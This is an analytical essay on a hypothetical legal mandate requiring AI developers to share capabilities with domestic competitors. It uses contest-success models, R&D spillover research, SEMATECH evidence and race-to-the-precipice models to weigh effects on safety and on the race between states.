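# Requiring AI developers to share at home while competing with rivals abroad

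## What a sharing mandate is and the argument for one

A sharing mandate is a legal duty on AI developers to give their domestic competitors access to capabilities, research or computing power. No country appears to have one. The argument for a mandate is that competition gives developers reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. A handful of companies, in the United States chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, spend very large sums to reach the next level of capability before the others do. If the law made each of them share part of what its spending buys, each would gain less from outspending the rest and might hurry less.

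The difficulty is that states are also racing each other, above all the United States and China. Whatever a government makes its companies share with one another may end up abroad, and a government that eases competition at home could lose ground to rival states.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow the domestic race if the others slowed too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and model two firms facing the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the model, when the risk is small relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival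 does. When the risk is large, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan declares that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI, and politicians of both parties talk in much the same way. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect such statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* in order to dispute them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants many assumptions of those who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work), but still concludes that racing is generally in no one's interest. The race between countries and the race between companies use some of the same resources. When Anthropic buys chips, it strengthens both its own position against OpenAI and the American position against China.

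### How far spending decides who wins

Economists describe such rivalries with a contest success function, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into each one's probability of winning. The usual choice goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying:

p_i = x_i^r / Σ x_j^r

Here x_i is the effort of contestant i (money, chips, staff), and the sum runs over all contestants. The exponent r, the decisiveness of the race, measures how strongly relative effort determines who wins. If two firms spend 60 and 40, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time at r = 1. At r = 2 its chance rises to 3,600 / (3,600 + 1,600), or about 69%, and at r = 5 to about 88%. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that as r falls towards zero the contest becomes a lottery in which spending makes no difference. As r grows without limit, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender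 wins for certain and the losers do not recover what they spent.

Dividing one firm's probability of winning by the other's gives its odds, (x_1 / x_2)^r. Spending one per cent more therefore raises a firm's odds by about r per cent, which is why *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) calls the exponent an elasticity. Only the ratio of budgets matters, so the odds stay the same if both firms double their spending.

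Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, interprets p either as a contestant's chance of winning the whole prize or as the share of the prize it wins. The share interpretation is often more natural for companies that split a market, and the chance interpretation suits talk of a single decisive breakthrough.

Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula based on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses that version and measures the difference in months of lead. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan chose that number to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so it isn't a measurement, and it can't be converted into a value of r. How decisive the real race is, at home or abroad, is still a guess.

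### Advantage, decisiveness and stakes

Arguments about AI races tend to conflate decisiveness with how far ahead a contestant is and how much winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, separates the three. Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability, σ is technological uncertainty (which works as the inverse of decisiveness), and W is the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. If both countries pause, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which does not depend on W. A lead equal to σ gives it a 73% chance. Halving σ raises that chance to 88% without any change in either country's capability.

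The value of winning also affects how much contestants are willing to spend. In Hirshleifer's model, each side maximises the value of the prize, V, times its chance of winning, minus its own spending. Under Tullock's formula, two equal rivals each spend rV/4, where r is the decisiveness of the contest (this holds for r up to 2). Doubling r has the same effect on spending as doubling V, so an observer who sees only heavy spending cannot tell whether a decisive contest or a large prize caused it. Gan faces the same problem because the assumed pace of racing fixes only the product of contest sensitivity and prize share, so Gan has to assume one to obtain the other.

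The distinction matters for policy because different measures change different quantities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first, because it lowers the stakes. Making competitors share their capabilities would leave the prize alone and change how far spending decides who gets it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is also discussing stakes when it warns that parties who place enormous value on being first will draw time and resources away from safety research. So is much of Arbel and Tokson's argument that the rewards of an AI lead are small and temporary. Even if they are right, the race between states could still be highly decisive, with the bigger spender nearly always collecting the modest reward.

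From here on, r stands for decisiveness in the race among domestic firms and R for decisiveness in the race between states.

### What a mandate could cover

The most drastic mandate would cover model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the company that paid to train it. A mandate to provide model access would be weaker, because competitors would send queries to the owner's servers, and the owner could log them or cut them off. A competitor could still use the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. A duty to disclose training methods would reveal how a model was made but leave each firm to find its own chips. A duty to disclose research results could extend to failed experiments, sparing rivals the expense of repeating them.

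Safety findings, such as how a model misbehaved in testing and what fixed it, seem like the mildest thing a mandate could require developers to share. In practice, sharing them may also mean sharing capabilities research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that most research is likely to mix the two.

All of these are forms of capability sharing, which differs from compute sharing, where one firm lets another use its chips and data centres. Compute sharing need not reveal any method, but it takes more directly from the giver, because a chip running a competitor's job can't run the owner's at the same time. A company that explains its training method can still use it. Capability sharing can also, at least for a while, make every domestic firm more capable, whereas compute sharing divides up a fixed national stock.

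Three existing or proposed policies resemble a sharing mandate but differ from it. One is voluntary open release, in which the developer decides what to publish and makes it available to the whole world. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's openly released Llama. A sharing mandate would remove the developer's choice and try to keep the benefit within the country.

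With subsidised public computing, the state buys chips and lends them to universities or start-ups. The leading developers give nothing up, and the gaps between them stay roughly the same.

Merging the developers into one national project would end the domestic race because only one developer would remain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments, because in their model splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Gan's calibration gives a similar result, though it assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power. Three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, while two put in 11%. A sharing mandate, by contrast, would leave the number of firms unchanged, and each firm would keep its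 owners and products and still decide how fast to go.

### The nearest proposals

No enacted law seems to require frontier developers to share capabilities with each other, and export controls work against such sharing by limiting who may receive controlled technology, even inside the country. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings on safety standards. It is voluntary and carries no penalties. Gan points out that it does not even require the companies to publish audit results.

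The closest proposal comes from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, it suggested that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results, so that any advance in capabilities from this research would benefit rivals too. The group would prefer that the United States open up all its AI research as part of an international deal, and does not recommend doing so alone.

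The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in the same month. It wants companies to share information about trends and risks in the automation of AI research, and Congress to pass transparency legislation. None of the recommendations would have companies share capabilities with one another. Several are meant to extend the American lead, and one would have federal agencies help companies fight distillation.

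Similar proposals exist, but hardly anyone has openly advocated a domestic sharing mandate, and nobody has tried one on frontier AI. The evidence for and against it therefore has to come from formal models, older sharing requirements in other industries, and research on how AI techniques spread.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from those parts, the case for a mandate runs as follows:

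1. Sharing lowers decisiveness in the race among domestic developers.
2. Lower decisiveness at home reduces racing and the neglect of safety.
3. The state can keep the benefits of sharing from foreign rivals.
4. The race between states does not become more decisive as a result.
5. The state can enforce compliance.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, a mandate has no point. Premises 3 and 4 concern its downsides, and a mandate might still be justified if they are only partly true, because a government could accept some leakage in return for a much safer industry at home.

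Gan offers the clearest support for the first two. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all the labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. With N labs, each then has a 1/N chance of winning the prize, however much it spends. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry and makes it more dangerous, so each lab has reason to weigh all of the added danger, not only its own part.

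In the calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With full and immediate publication, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an input taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Real sharing would also involve delays, which would again give the publishing lab a head start.

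This result could be a problem for a government that also worries about China. The labs slow down because they put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, which is close to stopping. Gan's model contains no foreign rivals, and Gan notes that publication confined to domestic labs would also need a limit on foreign access. Even with a perfect limit, a country could lose its lead if premise 2 holds as strongly as it does in the model, because its own companies would see little reason to push ahead.

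Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Leakage reduces a country's advantage, while an increase in R changes what any given advantage, or any extra billion of spending, is worth. If a mandate leaked nothing but raised R from 1 to 2, a country that outspends its rival by 60 to 40 would win 69% of the time instead of 60%, and its government might welcome the change. But for two evenly matched states, the same change doubles what each has reason to spend, and falling behind later would hurt either state's odds more, so a mandate could improve a country's odds and still leave it in a worse race.

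Labs' incentives work against the mandate most directly when it has to be enforced. In Gan's model, research that a lab keeps out of the common pool gives it a private reason to speed up again. A lab that uses everyone else's findings while withholding its own best work gains the head start that the mandate is meant to eliminate, partly at its rivals' expense.

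## How sharing changes the race among domestic developers

Suppose three companies each spend 100 on AI research, and the law makes them share half of what they learn. Each now benefits from its own 100 and half of its rivals' combined 200, which is twice as much research as before. But each also has less reason to spend, because part of any additional research helps its rivals. Whether a mandate slows the domestic race depends on which effect is larger.

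### A model of the domestic race

A small change to Tullock's formula lets us compare the two effects. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result or a forecast. Let firm i's effective effort be

e_i = x_i + s Σ x_j

where x_i is the firm's own spending, the sum runs over the other domestic firms, and s is the sharing rate, the fraction of each firm's effort that also benefits every other domestic firm. Effective effort stands for the capability a firm ends up with. It takes the place of spending in the contest success function, so firm i wins with probability e_i^r / Σ e_j^r.

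If n equal firms each spend x, each has an effective effort of x(1 + (n−1)s). When one of them spends 1% more, its own effective effort rises by 1 / (1 + (n−1)s) per cent, and each rival's rises by s / (1 + (n−1)s) per cent. The firm's odds depend on the ratio between the two, so they improve by r times the difference:

effective decisiveness = r(1−s) / (1 + (n−1)s)

With three firms, r = 1 and s = 0.5, this comes to 0.25, so a firm that spends 1% more improves its odds by only 0.25%. Premise 1 therefore holds in this model for any sharing rate above zero.

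To find out how much firms spend, assume, as Hirshleifer does, that each maximises its expected profit from a prize worth V to the winner. Firms stop adding money when one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly one unit. For equal firms, an extra unit raises the chance of winning by (n−1)/n², times effective decisiveness, divided by x. Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to one gives

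x = V r (n−1)(1−s) / (n²(1 + (n−1)s))

Each firm's capability is this amount times 1 + (n−1)s, which equals V r (n−1)(1−s) / n². This is (1−s) times its capability without sharing. Sharing lowers each firm's capability because the weaker incentives outweigh the benefit of seeing the other firms' work.

For three firms with r = 1 and V = 450, the results are:

| Sharing rate | Effective decisiveness | Spending per firm | Capability per firm | Capability if each firm still spent 100 |
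|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 75 | 90 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

At a sharing rate of one half, each firm spends 25 instead of 100 and reaches a capability of 50. Each still wins a third of the time but spends less, so its expected profit rises from 50 to 125.

The model assumes that the firms are identical, set their budgets once and at the same time, obey the mandate, and have no foreign rival. It also assumes that a competitor's findings can replace a firm's own research, and that the prize stays the same size however capable the firms become.

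Perhaps its least realistic assumption is that firms can cut their spending at once. A company that has already paid for its data centres has little reason to leave them idle, so the last column may better describe the first months of a mandate. If budgets took years to fall, the mandate would speed up AI development before slowing it down.

Sharing also narrows the capability gaps between firms. If two firms spend 60 and 40, a sharing rate of one half gives them capabilities of 80 and 70. The gap falls from 20 to 10, and at r = 1 the bigger spender's chance of winning falls from 60% to 53%. In general, a sharing rate of s multiplies every gap by (1−s).

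### What economists have found about shared research

Economists call the benefit that one firm's research brings to others a spillover. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that choose how much research to do, either jointly or separately, and then compete in selling their product. When spillovers are large, firms that choose jointly do more research than firms that choose separately, because a joint plan accounts for how much each firm's work helps the other. They do less when spillovers are small. The original article printed an inequality backwards, which obscured the result for small spillovers, and an erratum corrected it.

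A sharing mandate would make spillovers large but leave each company to set its own budget. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) find that a similar arrangement, which they call a competitive research joint venture, leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. This agrees with the (1−s) result, even though their firms compete in an ordinary product market rather than for a single prize.

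If the firms in such a venture also coordinate their budgets, the result reverses. In theory, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, pooling results without coordinating funding produces the least effective research of any arrangement, and doing both produces the most effective. A government that ordered sharing to slow a race would therefore need to be careful about letting companies plan their research together. In the fixed-prize model above, a cartel would agree to spend nothing. But AI research also creates new products and lowers costs, and companies that split those gains might well agree to do more research.

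Economists would ordinarily count the loss of research as a drawback of sharing. Amir, Garcia and colleagues find in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* that when spillovers are low, two competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does research although both would earn more if neither did. Consumers and society benefit because both firms do the research. A sharing mandate would release AI companies from a similar dilemma, partly to their customers' detriment, so its supporters have to argue that the added safety is worth that loss.

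In other models, sharing encourages firms to do more of their own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* lets firms do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that exchanging information increases both. Flamm and Wang illustrate how this could happen with two companies that must each finish three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. The total cost deters both, but if they split the preliminary work, each pays half as much for it, and the products may become worth developing. Likewise, an AI lab that was about to drop out might try for a frontier model if labs shared training methods.

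### Evidence from the chip industry

The SEMATECH consortium offers some evidence on how sharing affects competitors' research budgets. Fourteen American semiconductor companies founded it in 1987, after Japanese producers had taken much of their market. It worked on manufacturing methods with a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the Defense Department. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a joint facility in Texas.

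Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of the Sematech consortium's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it required members to fund research that each would otherwise have left to the others, so their spending should have risen. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it let members avoid repeating one another's work, so their spending should have fallen while each obtained the same knowledge.

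Irwin and Klenow collected data for 1970 to 1993 on 71 American chip firms, six of which had belonged to SEMATECH. They compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of non-members, controlling for the firm's age, its spending in the previous year, lasting differences between firms and conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. They estimated the total reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending, and concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted the evidence better.

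They also give a formula for how much members should save if joint research can replace their own. For a fall of 1.4 points, the formula implies that a dollar of consortium research was worth only about a tenth of a dollar of in-house research to each member. SEMATECH was therefore a rather shallow form of sharing, closer to the table's second row than its fourth.

Flamm and Wang had trouble reproducing the study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research relative to sales with those for research relative to assets, and one reported fall of about a percentage point was actually almost zero. When Flamm and Wang gave larger firms more weight, they still found a fall of about 1.5 points. Adding firms and five more years of data did not make the estimates more precise. They conclude that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", to the extent that such exercises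 can be believed.

Even if the original estimate is right, it shows only that members spent less on research than they otherwise would have. Their actual research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Under the sharing hypothesis, members learned as much as before for less money, which would not support premise 2. Irwin and Klenow also looked for an effect on productivity, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was one.

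SEMATECH was also voluntary. Members could leave with two years' notice, and they continued to do most of their research privately. A mandate that reached a company's best unreleased work would take away much more of its advantage, so the effect on budgets could be much larger. Theory supports premise 1 reasonably well, but there is little empirical evidence for it.

### Whether a less decisive race is safer

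Lower spending would reduce the danger that comes from moving fast, but a sharing mandate may also make companies more tempted to compete by cutting safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can improve their chances only by cutting safety. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

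The race tends to become more dangerous as the teams know more. For two teams with µ = 2 and enmity at its maximum, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When each knows both, the more capable team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a small lead takes few precautions.

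A sharing mandate would probably give companies more of this knowledge, since a rival's research results show how far it has got. More knowledge does not always make the race more dangerous. In the model, when µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

The narrowing of capability gaps is harder to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues do not model sharing, but it is easy to add. A sharing rate s multiplies every capability gap by (1−s), which has the same effect as multiplying µ by (1−s), and in their model a lower µ makes disaster more likely. With s = 0.5, µ falls from 2 to 1, and the risk of disaster when everything is public rises from 42% to 67%. With complete sharing, the teams would be equally capable and, in equilibrium, would take no safety precautions.

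Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies and discoveries because they expect it to build trust and so reduce enmity. If a sharing rate of one half also halved enmity, the risk would return to 42%. But a law that forces companies to hand their best work to competitors seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much, and could just as easily make them resent each other more.

Sharing the prize works better in this model than sharing capability, which reduces the leader's advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If the firms pledge half their profits and value the donations as highly as winning, a leader with a given advantage doubles its safety level, again up to a maximum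 of 1, so it is safer for a leader to be only slightly ahead.

Gan's model, in which full publication slows the labs almost to a stop, differs from the results above because its labs get ahead through capability research. The teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues get ahead by taking risks, and sharing leaves that advantage intact. Real companies do both. If a mandate gave every developer much the same model, one of them could still win customers by releasing its version a month earlier with less testing. So premise 2 looks plausible for spending but doubtful for safety, unless the state also sets minimum safety standards that companies can't lower in order to compete.

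### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simplified version of this position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game.

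The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, or the two split it if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

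The state of the race did predict unsafe choices, although the researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data. When a player had just chosen safely, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. After a round in which both had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter. This second result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Neither effect was quite significant in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered.

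The effect of a lead also depended on how the player had gained it. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, each additional step of lead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by nearly a fifth. Some players apparently pulled ahead by taking risks and then kept taking them.

A sharing mandate could make lagging companies safer by helping them catch up, but it could also make the leader less careful by removing its lead. In the experiment, leaders were more careful than those behind after safe play. By the experiment's estimates, these two effects would roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where only the winner's safety affects the outcome.

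The tendency to copy an opponent's unsafe choices may matter more for policy. A mandate that let companies see each other's safety work could reassure them that nobody was cutting corners, or reveal that some companies were. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment doesn't show which would happen, because it kept the rivalry the same in every group and never let players share anything. It is at best indirect evidence about a mandate.

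### Racing against a foreign rival

The case for premise 2 is weaker if a developer's main rival is abroad. If nothing leaks, a domestic mandate gives that rival nothing, so spending more still improves the developer's position against it, even though other domestic firms get part of the benefit.

In a second illustration, three domestic firms share with one another, but each competes only with its own foreign counterpart, for a prize of 400 with r = 1. Without sharing, each firm and its counterpart spend 100 and reach a capability of 100. With a sharing rate of one half, each domestic firm can reach 100 by spending only 50, because it gets the other 50 from its two compatriots. The mandate therefore halves the firms' spending without slowing them down, since each still has reason to reach 100 when its foreign rival is as strong and the prize as valuable as before.

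This is the sharing hypothesis that Irwin and Klenow favoured for SEMATECH, whose members were also competing with foreign firms. Their results cannot prove that this is why the members kept up their research, because the dollar fell and the United States made a chip trade agreement with Japan in the same years. But the episode fits a foreign race at least as well as the domestic model, in which sharing should have made members less capable.

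Most American developers presumably compete with domestic and foreign rivals at the same time. With three equal domestic firms, r = 1 and a sharing rate of one half, a firm that spends 1% more improves its odds by 0.25% against a domestic rival and by 0.5% against a foreign one. If the domestic firms share everything, the gain against a domestic rival falls to zero, but the gain against a foreign one is still a third of a per cent. How much a mandate slowed these firms would therefore depend on how much of the prize they expected to lose to foreign companies. An executive who says that the real competitor is China may be giving a reason why the firm would not slow down under a mandate.

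To find out whether companies had slowed down, a regulator would have to measure what their models can do, because spending can fall even when capability doesn't. A sharing rate of one half cuts spending by three quarters and capability by half when all the rivals are at home, but when they are all abroad, it cuts spending by half and leaves capability unchanged.

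## Whether sharing at home makes the interstate race more decisive

A sharing mandate could move a country ahead of its foreign rival or behind it, depending on whether its developers keep spending. Testing premise 4 requires separating that change in position from any change in how much difference spending makes in the race between states.

### Break-even leakage

Let E_A be the capability of country A's best developer, which here stands for the capability of the whole country. Country B achieves y by its own effort and also obtains a fraction λ of A's capability without paying for it, so B's total is y + λE_A. A's odds of winning are the ratio of the two capabilities raised to the power R:

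odds of A = (E_A / (y + λE_A))^R

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R = 2, y = 60 and λ = 0.2, and that A has three firms spending 100 each. Without sharing, A's capability is 100 and B's is 60 + 20 = 80. A's odds of winning are (100/80)², or about 1.56, which is a 61% chance.

Now A introduces a mandate with a sharing rate of one half. If its firms keep spending 100 each, A's capability doubles to 200. B also gains, because a fifth of A's larger capability leaks to it, but it only reaches 100. A's chance of winning rises to 80%.

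This assumes that the mandate leaves the leakage rate alone, although more people in more companies would now know each secret. To see how much extra leakage A can afford, divide the top and bottom of the ratio by E_A, which turns it into 1 / (y/E_A + λ). Sharing lowers y/E_A, and leakage raises λ. The mandate therefore helps A only if

rise in λ < y (1/E_before − 1/E_after)

In the example, the right-hand side is 60 × (1/100 − 1/200) = 0.3, so the break-even leakage rate is 0.5. At that rate, B has a capability of 160 against A's 200, and A's chance of winning is again 61%.

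The condition does not include R, so a government could apply it without knowing how decisive the interstate race is. The government would still need estimates of B's own strength and of leakage before and after the mandate, which are hard to get.

The condition also implies that A can tolerate less extra leakage against a weak rival than against a strong one. If y were 20 instead of 60, the leakage rate could rise by only 0.1. A rival that gets most of its capability from A improves almost in step with A, so A gains little by pooling its research. However productive sharing was, the tolerable rise in λ could never exceed y/E_before, which is 0.6 in the original example.

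This analysis counts leaked capability as an addition to B's own work. When B has already discovered what leaks, the leak does less harm than the formula implies.

### If the firms slow down

The 80% figure depends on firms continuing to spend 100 each. In the fixed-prize model of the domestic race, they would cut spending to 25 each, and A's capability would fall to 50. B would then have 70, including 10 from leakage, and A's chance of winning would drop to 34% even without any extra leakage. Stopping leakage altogether would raise that chance only to 41%, because B would still have 60 against A's 50.

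To bring A's capability back to 100 under the mandate, each firm would have to spend 50. In the same model, the government could bring this about by paying half of every firm's research costs. A would regain its old capability for a total of 150 instead of 300, with the government contributing 75. The subsidy would restore A's position abroad, but its developers would also advance as fast as they did before the mandate, so the safety case for the mandate would have to rest on something other than slowing development.

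A could cut its effort to 50 and keep its 61% chance only if B also cut its effort from 60 to 30, which a domestic law cannot make B do.

The drop to 34% is probably too pessimistic, because firms that compete only with foreign counterparts would choose to spend 50 without a subsidy, as in the second illustration of the previous section. The result also depends on the assumption about costs, and research on competition between groups helps explain why.

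Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, study groups whose members all benefit if their group wins and are therefore tempted to leave the effort to one another. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that this temptation makes large groups less effective than small ones. Esteban and Ray find that Olson's conclusion is guaranteed only when both each extra unit of effort is as burdensome as the last and the members divide the whole prize among themselves. If doubling one's effort quadruples the burden, the larger group has the better chance of winning, however much of the prize its members must divide, even though each member does less.

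When costs rise less steeply, the result depends on how much of the prize is a shared benefit, meaning one that every member can enjoy in full. National security is a shared benefit, but a government contract is not. If each 1% increase in effort raises the cost of an extra unit by 0.5%, the result holds when half of each member's gain is a shared benefit.

The fixed-prize model makes both assumptions that favour Olson: each unit of research costs the same however much a firm does, and only the winner benefits. Suppose instead that doubling a firm's research effort quadruples the cost. At a sharing rate of one half, each firm then cuts its effort from 100 to 50, rather than 25. Each firm also receives half of what the other two produce, so its capability stays at 100, and A keeps its 61% chance.

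Developers that all want the same chips, electricity and researchers probably do face rising costs, at least for some years. But Esteban and Ray assume that members of a group don't compete with one another, whereas OpenAI and Google do, so their result shows only that free-riding need not make a country weaker, not how much American developers would cut back.

### What leakage does to the value of spending

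If all of A's firms spend 1% more, A's capability rises by 1%, but some of the improvement leaks to B. A's odds therefore improve by less than R per cent. The actual figure is

effective interstate decisiveness = R y / (y + λE_A)

The same formula gives how much B's odds improve when B increases its own effort by 1%, because only a share y of its capability comes from that effort.

Effective interstate decisiveness is 2 × 60/80 = 1.5 before the mandate and 2 × 60/160 = 0.75 at break-even leakage. Country A has a 61% chance of winning in both cases, but at break-even leakage an extra 1% of spending raises either country's chance by half as much as before the mandate.

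| Case | Spending per firm | Leakage rate | A's capability | B's capability | A's chance of winning | Effective interstate decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Sharing, same spending | 100 | 0.2 | 200 | 100 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Sharing, same spending, break-even leakage | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 61% | 0.75 |
| Sharing, firms cut spending | 25 | 0.2 | 50 | 70 | 34% | 1.7 |
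| Sharing, half of research costs subsidised | 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 61% | 1.5 |

Leakage makes premise 4 easier to satisfy for the same reason that it undermines premise 3. If a government could stop all leakage, effective decisiveness would equal R with or without a mandate. If it couldn't, both its own spending and its rival's would count for less. A government that cares only about staying ahead will find little reassurance in this, but one that mainly fears escalating budgets might accept some loss of advantage in exchange.

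When firms cut their spending, effective decisiveness rises from 1.5 to 1.7, even though R is still 2. A has less to leak, so B's capability depends more on B's own effort. Each extra unit of capability would now raise A's chance of winning by about 0.77 percentage points, compared with 0.36 before the mandate, so A's government would have more than twice as much reason to pay its firms to speed up again.

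B might also change its plans. Before the mandate, an extra unit of effort raises B's chance of winning by about 0.59 points. This gain rises slightly, to 0.64, if A's firms cut back. It falls to about 0.3 if A's firms share and keep spending, whether or not leakage increases, because B then has a larger total to improve on. So in this model B has less reason to spend when A surges ahead, if it values winning as much as before. But a government that saw A's surge as a threat to its survival might value winning more and increase its spending.

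### When luck averages out

A mandate could also change R, because decisiveness depends on luck as well as spending. Two labs with the same budget may get quite different results if one happens to try a training method that works. When three labs work separately, the luckiest one determines the country's capability. If they combine their independent research, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the country's capability follows its spending more closely.

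The size of this effect depends on how luck is distributed. If each lab's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best result among three equal labs has a standard deviation of about 0.75, while the average of the three has one of about 0.58. If both countries move from relying on their best lab to pooling all three, spending therefore matters roughly 1.3 times as much when the race is close.

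In the example, this would raise R from 2 to about 2.6. A's original lead would give it a 64% chance of winning instead of 61%, and its chance after its firms cut spending would fall from 34% to 29%. A sharing rate of one half would produce nearly all of the effect. R would rise by a larger factor, about 1.6, under the distribution of luck that leads exactly to Tullock's formula, which allows for occasional results far better than the rest.

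But a domestic mandate applies to only one country. If only A pools its labs, B's luck varies as much as before, and with normally distributed luck the factor is only about 1.1. A also loses the benefit of choosing the best of three separate attempts, which is worth about 0.85 of a standard deviation. Pooling would have to add enough capability to make up for this loss, which the break-even calculation above ignores.

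If the other firms copy the best lab, R does not change, because the best lab already determined the country's capability. An order to hand over model weights would have much the same effect. A duty to disclose research results, including failed experiments, seems more likely to let firms combine their independent work. So an order to share weights, which reveals the most finished technology, might do the least to make the interstate race more decisive.

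Labs in one country also tend to have similar luck, since they read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar chips. If half of the variation in their results were common to all three labs, the factor of 1.3 would fall below 1.1. These figures follow from probability theory, but it is hard to say how much luck matters in frontier AI research.

Leakage could easily outweigh averaging. At break-even leakage, multiplying effective interstate decisiveness by 1.3 to account for averaging would raise it from 0.75 to about 1, still well below the original 1.5. If leakage stayed at 0.2 and firms kept spending, the same factor would raise it from 1.2 to about 1.6, slightly above the original value. Averaging therefore threatens premise 4 mainly when the government succeeds in keeping shared research at home.

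### Whether the rivalry moves abroad

Even if R stays the same, companies that compete less with each other might put more effort into competing with foreign ones. Münster (2004) models this in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*. Each group member divides one unit of time among producing something, fighting the other members for a share of it, and helping the group fight other groups. If the fight within the groups becomes less decisive, members put more time into production and the fight between groups.

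Suppose two countries have three companies each, the domestic and interstate contests both have a decisiveness of 1, production has constant returns to scale, and all output is contested. Under Münster's formulas, each company spends two thirds of its time on domestic rivals and one sixth on the other country. A sharing rate of one half lowers the effective decisiveness at home to 0.25. Each company then divides its time equally between production, domestic rivals and the other country, so its effort against the other country doubles.

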